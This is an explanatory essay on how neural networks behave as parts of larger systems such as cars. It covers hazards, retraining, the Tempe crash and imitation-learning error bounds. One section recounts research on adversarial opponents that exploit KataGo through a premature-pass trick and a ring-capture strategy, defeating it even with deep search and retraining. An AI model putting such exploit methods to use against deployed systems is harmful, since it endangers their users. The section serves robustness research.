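# Neural networks as components of larger decision systems: how embedding changes failures, auditing and oversight

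## What it means for a neural network to be one part of a system

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. A programmer writes the procedure but not the numbers. Neural networks recognise objects in pictures, transcribe speech, predict when machines will break and write text. Some are used alone, with a person entering an input and reading the output. Many others are parts of larger systems, in which sensors, ordinary software, machinery and people also affect the outcome.

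Placing a network inside such a system raises three questions. Does the network fail differently than it would alone? Can an auditor later work out why the system acted as it did, and which part was responsible? How much oversight does the network need, from people or from other parts of the system? All three questions are harder to answer when the network keeps learning after release.

### An obstacle detector, alone and in a car

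Consider a network that finds obstacles in photographs. A photograph reaches it as a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, a typical unit computes

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

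and the w's and b are the network's *weights*. (Strictly, b is a "bias", but most people count it among the weights.) The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The last layer's numbers describe boxes: where in the picture an object is, what type of object it is, and a confidence score.

Training sets the network's weights. People first draw and label boxes around objects in many photographs. A formula, the loss function, turns the network's mistakes on those photographs (missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes) into a single number, the loss L. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a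 US National Academies committee, notes that the loss rarely reaches zero. Even zero loss on the training photographs would not guarantee that the network labels a new street photograph correctly.

When someone runs this detector on a folder of holiday pictures and looks at the boxes, it is a *standalone model*, a trained network whose output goes straight to a user, with no other part checking or acting on it. If it misses a bus, the picture lacks a label. The same detector, with the same weights, can also be put in a car. There, a camera feeds it images, another program uses each box to estimate where the object is on the road, a planner chooses a speed and a path, and the brakes carry out the choice. In the car, the detector is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The car and its driver together form a *decision system*,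 which includes everything that turns inputs into actions.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) connected YOLOv8s, a popular object detector, to a simple braking controller. The detector had been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and they used it unchanged. The controller responds only to objects that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the car. It computes the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres behind the most pressing object and picks one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. The scenes came from recorded drives, so the commands did not control a real car.

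### A failed part and a dangerous whole

A *component failure* is an output that breaks the component's specification. A *system hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. This definition comes from Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis. For example, it is a hazard if a vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. Brake failure is a possible cause of that hazard, but is not itself a hazard because it describes the state of a part.

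A component often fails without creating a hazard. If the detector misses a car that is driving away on a side street, it has failed, but nothing dangerous follows. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) accounts for this when scoring detectors by weighting each object according to how near it is, how close its path comes to the car, and whether the two could collide within ten seconds. One vehicle within 30 metres of the car but heading elsewhere gets a middling weight of 0.60. Standard scores count every miss equally, so they can also hide dangerous failures. According to *EPSM* (2025), detectors with high scores may still make the few errors that could cause severe accidents.

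Hazards can also arise when the detector works correctly. Pham Cong and Luong ran their detector on small images and again on larger, sharper ones. In two of their scenes, it missed a bus in the small image and found it in the large one. In one scene the bus stood in the car's path, and the controller correctly slowed down. In the other the bus stood to the side, but the position estimate wrongly placed it in the car's path, and the controller braked hard on a clear road. Braking like that is a hazard with a lorry close behind, and here it followed from a correct detection. Over 3,376 frames, the sharper images changed the braking score on only 273, and made it worse on 39.6 percent of those. Each frame was tested separately, so the results describe single decisions and not whole drives.

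A system can be hazardous even when every part meets its specification, unlike in the bus example, where the position estimate arguably failed. Suppose a car's detector is specified to report any stationary vehicle within 60 metres, and always does. The brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, as specified, and the planner keeps to a permitted 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs v²/2a = 900/12 = 75 metres to stop. If the detector first reports a stationary vehicle at 60 metres, the car will hit it at about 48 km/h. Testing the detector on photographs could not reveal this hazard, because it depends on the car's speed and braking.

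Real accidents have happened this way. Leveson and Thomas recount that the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as such sensors do. The software requirements did not mention these signals, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Making a part more reliable is therefore different from making the whole system safer. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, borrows an example from Leveson: thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve does more good. In the example above, a speed limit of 95 km/h serves the same purpose as the valve. It brings the stopping distance under 60 metres without changing the detector. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*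 (2025), a modelling study, supports the same distinction. Once the car had detected a hazard correctly and in time, the risk of an accident depended entirely on how often the driving policy, the part that chooses the manoeuvre, went wrong. But the study's settings made perception failures rare, so it cannot show that driving policies matter more than detectors in general.

### Frozen models, periodic retraining and online learning

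The detector described so far is a *frozen model*, a network whose weights do not change after release. In *continual learning*, training continues after release. It takes two forms, which pose very different problems. In *periodic retraining*, the maker trains a new version offline, checks it, and then releases it. In *online learning*, the weights change while the system operates, with no release step before the changes take effect. A car maker that collects pictures from its fleet and sends out an improved detector every few months is doing periodic retraining. A detector that adjusted its own weights while the car was being driven would be learning online.

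As of 2026, makers normally seem to keep their models frozen and occasionally replace them with retrained versions. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, since a reliable count is hard to find. The National Academies list online learning among "more specialized approaches" and recommend retraining as the way to update safety-critical systems.

Periodic retraining can be very fast, so speed does not distinguish it from the other form. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, described a process that can produce a new *checkpoint* (a saved set of weights) every five hours, using users' reactions to the assistant's suggestions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, each candidate goes through a set of tests for lost abilities before it reaches users, which makes the process periodic retraining.

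Retraining from scratch can also be impractical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all, and a model that learns only from the newest configuration tends to get worse at the older ones, which is called forgetting. Methods designed to limit forgetting outperformed the alternatives, including online learning, and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent in comparison. This was an experiment on Bosch's data, so it provides little evidence about what most factories use.

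When a photo sorter stands alone, the effect of an update, good or bad, shows up directly in its labels. In a car, engineers have tested the planner and the brakes together with the old detector. Pham Cong and Luong also swapped whole detectors, and even in three clear upgrades the new detector made the braking decision worse on 40.7 to 44.2 percent of the frames where it made any difference. An improved component therefore still needs a fresh test of the system. Periodic retraining at least leaves time for that test. Under online learning, the weights keep changing after the test, so the car no longer runs on the weights that were tested.

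### Is safety a property of the model?

If a correct detection can cause a dangerous stop, it is unclear what "a safe detector" would mean. People who work on language models have disagreed about the same problem. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and that the malicious part is the linked web page, which the model writing the email never receives. The model could therefore be made to reliably refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Since an attacker can always leave out the incriminating context, they conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with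 them. They also say that the essay is mainly about misuse and that the argument holds "less strongly" for accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point holds for the car. Nobody can call the detector safe or unsafe without knowing how fast the car goes, which other sensors it has and what the planner does with a box. For example, Pham Cong and Luong found that the same change in detections changed one published planner's safety score in 45 of 1,440 situations and another's in 5. But the reasoning about attackers does not apply well to the car, because nobody is hiding the car's purpose from the people who train its detector, and they can choose training pictures to suit it.

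In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe accepted several of these points but rejected the blanket conclusion. He argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to tell which. The car example also supports his view. If the detector misses pedestrians at dusk, training it on more dusk pictures will help every car that uses it, whereas no planner can brake for a person the sensors haven't detected. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a similar view among supporters of governing AI at the model stage, who hold that action at training and release can reduce the risks of many later uses at once.

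Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can judge safety, which is partly a different question from O'Keefe's about where one can usefully act. An engineer can judge the safety of the whole car and still decide that the cheapest repair is in the detector.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a stricter version of the system view in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common accuracy score). They treat benchmark results, robustness and alignment as properties of components, which are necessary for responsible design but never enough to establish safety, even when one enormous model performs nearly all of the system's functions. Their "system" includes company incentives and review procedures, and they reject talk of risk from AI as such. But *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on how people might lose control of AI, also starts from the premise that safety is a system property, so sharing that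 premise evidently does not settle how much to fear from AI.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers the most useful terms for the dispute. *Downstream* safety is traditional safety engineering, which starts from a particular use, lists the hazards and traces their causes. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while in a factory the main protection may be a switch that disables it before maintenance. *Upstream* safety examines what a general-purpose model can do, whatever the application, mostly through tests and through experts who try to provoke bad behaviour.

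To connect the two, McDermid and colleagues suggest "deviation classes", general ways of going wrong that upstream work identifies and downstream work then interprets. One is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. For a car that moves from France to Germany, the downstream work would include checking whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look the same have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, which affects how far away the detector can pick them up. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, but it shows that testing the detector on its own can identify likely weaknesses without settling whether the car is safe.

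### How safety engineers assess a system with a learned part

The National Academies' committee looked almost entirely at what happens downstream of the network. It covered systems that can cause physical harm, such as cars, medical robots and power grids, but not chatbots. The committee starts from the gap between the accuracy of neural networks and the reliability that safety requires. An image classifier from 2019 was right on 97.0 percent of a standard set of photographs, while a common target for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, since mislabeling a photograph is not the same as a dangerous failure of a car, and the report describes the field as of the end of 2024. But no likely gain in accuracy would close a gap that large, and the committee concludes that the rest of the system has to provide the missing reliability.

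Adding sensors is one way to catch obstacles that the camera's detector misses. If the detector misses 3 obstacles in 100 and a radar misses 1 in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle 3 times in 100,000, provided the misses are independent. They would not be independent if mud covered the front of the car, because it could impair both sensors at once. McDermid and colleagues list such common causes of failure among the special concerns in complex systems.

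To assess a system's safety, engineers usually list the hazards, rate each by likelihood and severity, and devise safeguards. They write safety requirements for the whole system and for its parts, build the system, test it against the requirements, and monitor it in service. They often produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

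Engineers cannot write requirements for a learned component in the usual way. Nobody can write down what a car looks like in pixels, for example. The National Academies observe that the component's specification is instead its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. This also makes it harder to tell when the component has failed, because many inputs have no written rule for the correct output.

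The committee proposes dividing the system's work into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and specifying how much training data the component needs for each one and how varied that data must be. Engineers then plot accuracy against the amount of data, estimate the cost of reaching a given accuracy, and set a target. The target depends partly on how hard it would be to handle the remaining errors elsewhere in the design, a consideration that doesn't arise for a standalone model.

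Embedding also requires the detector's confidence to be *calibrated*, meaning that detections made with 99 percent confidence are right 99 times in 100. Calibration matters because the planner should slow down when the detector cannot identify an object at 100 metres. The system also needs a way to detect when an input is unlike anything in the training data, or when the car has left the conditions it was designed for. A separate team should test all this with its own data, partly to catch shortcuts, such as one network's reliance on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

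These checks assume that the data already vary in all the ways that matter, which the committee says nobody can test before release. Data for driving on open roads will not vary in all those ways. The committee therefore asks for an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new kinds of objects and situations, collect data on them and retrain the network. This makes periodic retraining a safety measure for a car on public roads, but each round changes a component that the rest of the car was tested with.

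## How a component's error becomes a system's error

An error in a standalone model's output reaches the user unchanged. In a car, several other programs lie between the detector and the brakes, and each can change the error's effect. Some absorb the error, while others delay the car's response or turn a small error into a large one.

### From a score to the brakes

Suppose a camera detector draws a box around a pedestrian at dusk and gives it a confidence score of 0.52. The next program keeps only boxes that score above a *threshold*, say 0.5. If the score in the next picture is 0.48, the program drops the box, and later programs get no record of the pedestrian. A much larger fall, from 0.95 to 0.65, wouldn't remove the box. Engineers can lower the threshold, but then more shadows and signposts get through. They also can't count on mistakes having low scores. *Safety Monitoring of Machine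 Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

The box also has a label, and the harm from a wrong label depends on what the car does with it. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that stops the car for a pedestrian but only slows it slightly for a moving vehicle. Labelling a van as a lorry doesn't change how such a car brakes, but if the system labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the car slows slightly when it should stop.

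A *tracker* then links the boxes from successive pictures into one object with a position and a velocity. It can absorb a single missed detection by extending the object's last known path. It may also wait for several detections in a row before reporting a new object, to filter out false alarms. At ten pictures a second, the fifth detection comes 0.4 seconds after the first. But the tracker can also amplify errors, because it calculates velocity by dividing a change in position by a short time. A position error of half a metre between two pictures a tenth of a second apart becomes a velocity error of 5 metres per second, enough to make someone standing on the kerb appear to run into the road. Averaging over more pictures reduces this error but takes longer.

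The planner predicts each object's path and checks whether it crosses the car's. Many errors have no effect beyond this step. For example, placing an object on the far pavement 2 metres from its true position doesn't change what the car does. But near the edge of the car's path, an error of a few centimetres can change whether the car drives on or brakes hard.

A delay in the earlier steps can make the car hit an obstacle at a higher speed, because braking starts later. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs just over 33 metres to stop. If an obstacle is exactly that far away and the earlier steps take half a second, the car covers 10 metres before braking starts and hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 10) ≈ 11 metres per second, or 39 km/h. A false alarm that lasts for one picture has a much smaller effect, because a tenth of a second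 of braking reduces the speed by only 0.6 metres per second.

### Failure rates for parts in series and redundant parts

Engineers often start with a simpler model, in which each part either works or fails. When parts are in *series*, the system needs all of them to work. If they fail independently, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is close to the sum of the p's when they are small. Suppose the detector fails on 3 obstacles in 100, the tracker on 1 in 100, the planner on 1 in 1,000 and the brakes on 1 in 100,000. The chain then fails on about 4.1 obstacles in 100. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the detector, so better brakes would make no visible difference.

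*Redundant* parts do the same job, and the system fails only if all of them fail. For the detector and radar described earlier, with miss rates of 3 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, independence gave 3 joint misses in 100,000. Now suppose that in 1 encounter in 10,000, mud blinds both sensors, and that each sensor's overall miss rate stays as it was. If c is the probability of mud, and p′ and q′ are the two miss rates without it, both sensors miss with probability

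c + (1 − c)p′q′

This comes to about 12.7 misses in 100,000, more than four times the earlier figure, and mud causes 10 of them. Keeping the sensors clean would reduce the total far more than halving the detector's miss rate, which would only lower it to about 11.3.

This arithmetic suits hardware better than software. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are instead systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that methods that assume random failures are unsuitable for AI.

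A detector that misses a pedestrian in one picture will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, because successive pictures are nearly identical and a frozen network usually gives them nearly identical outputs. If the detector misses 3 pedestrians in 100, formulas that assume independent misses give a rate of about two in 100 million for missing the same pedestrian in five successive pictures. These formulas are still useful for finding out how much a design depends on independence, but I would not trust the failure rates they produce for a learned component.

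### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timed record of what the software did. It attributes the labels the software gave to objects to a "perception process" that combined cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and does not separate the learned parts of that process from the rest.

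The sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
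| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound; plan to slow gradually |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains why the changing labels mattered so much. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, while an "other" object had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, which were the best evidence that she was crossing the road.

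Even a correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the street to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity, but only while the label "pedestrian" persisted. If the same perception software had only been captioning a video, a viewer would have seen a box around a woman with a bicycle and a caption that kept changing, which is a fairly minor fault.

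The next delay was deliberate. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded a warning and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

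The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the suppression affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 50 to 55 km/h, because the braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up fully. Uber later raised its limit on the rate of build-up to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no suppression, the impact speed would have been about 35 to 40 km/h. Either change alone would have reduced the impact speed much less.

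The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the automated system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered an emergency. Even so, it avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

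That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme according to its records. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

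The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera. Research on automation also finds that people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails. Improving the software can therefore make the operator a worse backup, so the operator is not independent of the software in the way the arithmetic above assumes.

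The perception software's error was that it never settled on the right label. The lost history, the missing goal, the suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo system were choices in the design around it. Uber changed all four after the crash. When it reran the crash data through software from September 2018, the car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That version also labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, so the rerun does not show how much the design changes would have achieved without better perception.

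### How retraining one part can break another

Uber's one-second delay compensated for false alarms from the perception software it used at the time. If a retrained version had produced fewer false alarms, the delay would have been much less useful but would still have held back the car's response to real hazards by a second. Uber removed the delay in stages, checking the effect as it went, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top test speed of 40 km/h.

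In a 2015 paper on the hidden difficulties of maintaining machine-learning systems, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called the general problem *entanglement* and summarized it as changing anything changes everything. For example, a model may learn during training to compensate for a systematic error in one of its input signals. If someone later corrects the signal, the model still compensates and its output gets worse.

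The same can happen in a car. Suppose a detector draws its boxes 5 percent too tall. A second program estimates distance from box height, so its estimates are too short. An engineer corrects them by multiplying by 1.05. A retrained detector then draws the boxes correctly and does better on every test of the detector alone, but the car now estimates that an obstacle 60 metres away is 63 metres away, and it brakes too late. No error message appears, because the new boxes have the same format as the old ones. Similarly, if the old network's scores were too high and the new network's are accurate, a threshold that suited the old scores may reject real pedestrians.

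Sculley and colleagues discuss keeping a fixed version of a signal as a precaution until the parts that depend on it have been checked against the new one. Periodic retraining allows this, but online learning allows it only if the system also keeps a frozen copy of the network.

Recent evidence on entanglement is indirect. The detector upgrades that Pham Cong and Luong tested in 2026 made many braking decisions worse, but their controller was a simple rule that nobody had tuned to the old detector's mistakes. Their result therefore shows that an upgrade can move errors around, but not what happens when a controller has been tuned to the old ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. An opponent that beat an early checkpoint did poorly against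 later ones, and one that beat the latest checkpoint did poorly against the early one. This suggests that a safeguard built around one version's weaknesses may not suit the next. Neither experiment measures how often such mismatches break a working product.

### Can a search algorithm correct a network?

KataGo also offers a test of the hope that a good algorithm around a network will correct its mistakes. In Go, two players take turns to place stones on a board, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. For any position, KataGo's network estimates the probability that each move is the right one to play, and the chance of winning. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In a simplified form, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

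Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, Q is the average chance of winning in the positions explored after it, N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. On reaching a new position, the search asks the network for an estimate and uses the result to update Q for the moves that led there. The number of *visits* measures how much searching KataGo does before each move.

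Search can correct an error when the network rates a move highly but gives low estimates for the positions that follow. The move's average value then falls, and the search turns to other moves. But the move ratings and the position estimates both depend on the same network. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search averages many estimates that share the same error.

Wang and colleagues trained their opponents by playing them against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query its network but had no access to its weights. The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

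A second opponent, trained against the protected version, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo without the passing rule still lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. It lost 82 percent with a million visits and 72 percent with ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but search clearly helped somewhat. KataGo's own estimates gave little warning, typically putting its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsing only one move before the capture.

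The opponent was not good at Go in general, and even amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, by contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start and beat KataGo two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that most observers had expected KataGo to win.

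Retraining did not remove the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from ring positions. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a retrained version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the opponent won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more extensive defences. All three failed against newly trained opponents, even at 65,536 visits. A KataGo network from May 2024, trained much more on ring positions, lost 56 percent of its games. Another version, trained for nine rounds against successively improved opponents, lost 42 percent. The third defence used a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the original architecture was to blame.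 It lost 78 percent. More search did defeat some attacks. One opponent beat the nine-round version in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096.

These opponents had as many practice games as they needed against a fixed target. Road users do not normally search for a detector's weaknesses in this way, so the win rates do not indicate how often a car would fail. They show that a surrounding algorithm can make a system superhuman on average and still leave a serious weakness in place. The hand-written passing rule worked better against the one trick it covered, because it relied on the rules of Go and not on the network's estimates, but it did not protect against the ring.

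## Why a network can pass its own tests and still fail in the loop

KataGo lost when an opponent led it into positions that its network misjudged. Even without an opponent, a network that steers a vehicle can reach situations it misjudges, because its outputs move the vehicle and so change what the sensors pick up next. A system in which a component's outputs affect its later inputs is called a *closed loop*.

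A test on recorded pictures gives a fair estimate of how a photo sorter will do on similar pictures, because mislabeling one picture doesn't change the next. The same kind of test can mislead engineers about a network that steers a car, which works in a closed loop because its steering affects the pictures it receives next. A human drove the car that made the recording, so every picture shows the road from where the human had steered. If the network would have steered too far left, the test counts one small error and moves on to the next recorded picture. On a real road, the car would move left, and the next picture would come from a position that the recording may not include.

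### How errors compound

Many driving networks learn by imitation. The training data pair each recorded situation with what the human did, and the network learns to do the same. Researchers call the network a *policy*, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, and they call the human the *expert*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse than the expert such a policy can do:

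J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over those steps, and J(π*) is the expert's. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. The result assumes that each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and that ε is the true error rate, not an estimate from a small test. It assumes nothing about whether the policy can recover from a mistake, so it has to allow for the worst case.

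As long as the policy copies the expert, it stays in situations like those in the recordings, so its chance of making a first mistake somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be somewhere unfamiliar and get every remaining step wrong, for a total of at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected total of at most T²ε mistakes.

Suppose a driving policy errs once in 1,000 decisions and makes ten decisions a second. Over ten seconds it makes T = 100 decisions, and the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. A photo sorter with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 pictures. Now suppose a single mistake puts the car off the road for good, and each step off the road costs 1. The car then spends an average of 4.9 of its 100 steps off the road. Over twenty seconds, the sorter's expected mistakes double to 0.2, but the car's expected steps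 off the road nearly quadruple, to 18.8.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ordinary driving is usually more forgiving, because a car that drifts slightly within its lane still gets pictures much like those in the recordings. The bound is a reason to distrust tests on recorded data, but it cannot predict how often a particular car will crash.

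### Training on the policy's own states

The bound improves if ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Ross and colleagues proved that in this case

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always recover at a cost of 5, the bound in the example above would fall from 10 to 0.5, and doubling the length of the drive would only double it. But if one mistake can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

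Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in those situations. The policy first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The training program adds these examples to the old ones and trains a new policy on all of them, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested this in a racing game where a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

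DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in situations that a competent driver would avoid, and a safe place for the policy to make mistakes, which for cars usually means a simulator. Its guarantee also assumes that some policy does well on all the collected examples. Each retrained version drives slightly differently, so it can reach situations that the previous version never did.

### Do scores on recorded drives predict closed-loop driving?

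*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading driving models could turn at a junction. These models plan a path from camera images, and researchers mostly compare them on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a model gets a recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. The four released models with a current NAVSIM score successfully planned 86 to 95 percent of the benchmark's turns. The same four passed only 9 to 68 percent of turns in closed-loop tests, where each model's steering affected the situations it faced next. These tests ran in three simulators built from recordings of real streets. They used a more lenient pass rule than the NAVSIM test, so stricter marking does not explain the drop. Traffic was not the main problem either, since the cars hit no other vehicle in about nine out of ten failed turns.

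The failures fit compounding error. Inside a junction, one model's plan left a narrow corridor around the human driver's path on 2 to 3 percent of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and on 12 percent when it planned from positions it had reached itself. Gao and colleagues also rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, which made three models fail between 18 and 32 percent of the turns they had otherwise passed, each in the direction it handled worse. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.

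In another experiment, each new plan in 71 failed turns was rotated to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. The result shows how small the missing adjustment was, but a real car could not use this correction because it requires knowing the path a human would have taken.

They then trained part of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose lane-keeping model was not designed for such turns. Its pass rate in one simulator rose from 19 to 51 percent after training on recorded drives, and to 76 percent after a further stage based on DAgger. Its pass rates also rose to 56 and 47 percent in the two simulators where it had not trained. Without the examples from the policy's own driving, the pass rates were 9 to 15 points lower.

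Training the car to recover from deliberate pushes off its line worked less well. It recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them, but it got no better at the turns it drove by itself. This was one model with most of its weights frozen, so the result may not hold for others. Still, it suggests that the unfamiliar situations useful for training are those the policy itself causes.

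Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator and controller. One model passed 68 percent of turns in one simulator and 9 percent in another, and models generally did best in the simulator their developers had used. Replacing the controller that follows the planned path halved the number of turns the retrained policy passed in one simulator. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that a planner tuned to raise its score could score higher under one method of turning plans into motion and lower under another. A closed-loop score therefore describes a network with a particular controller and simulator, and a different car needs its own test.

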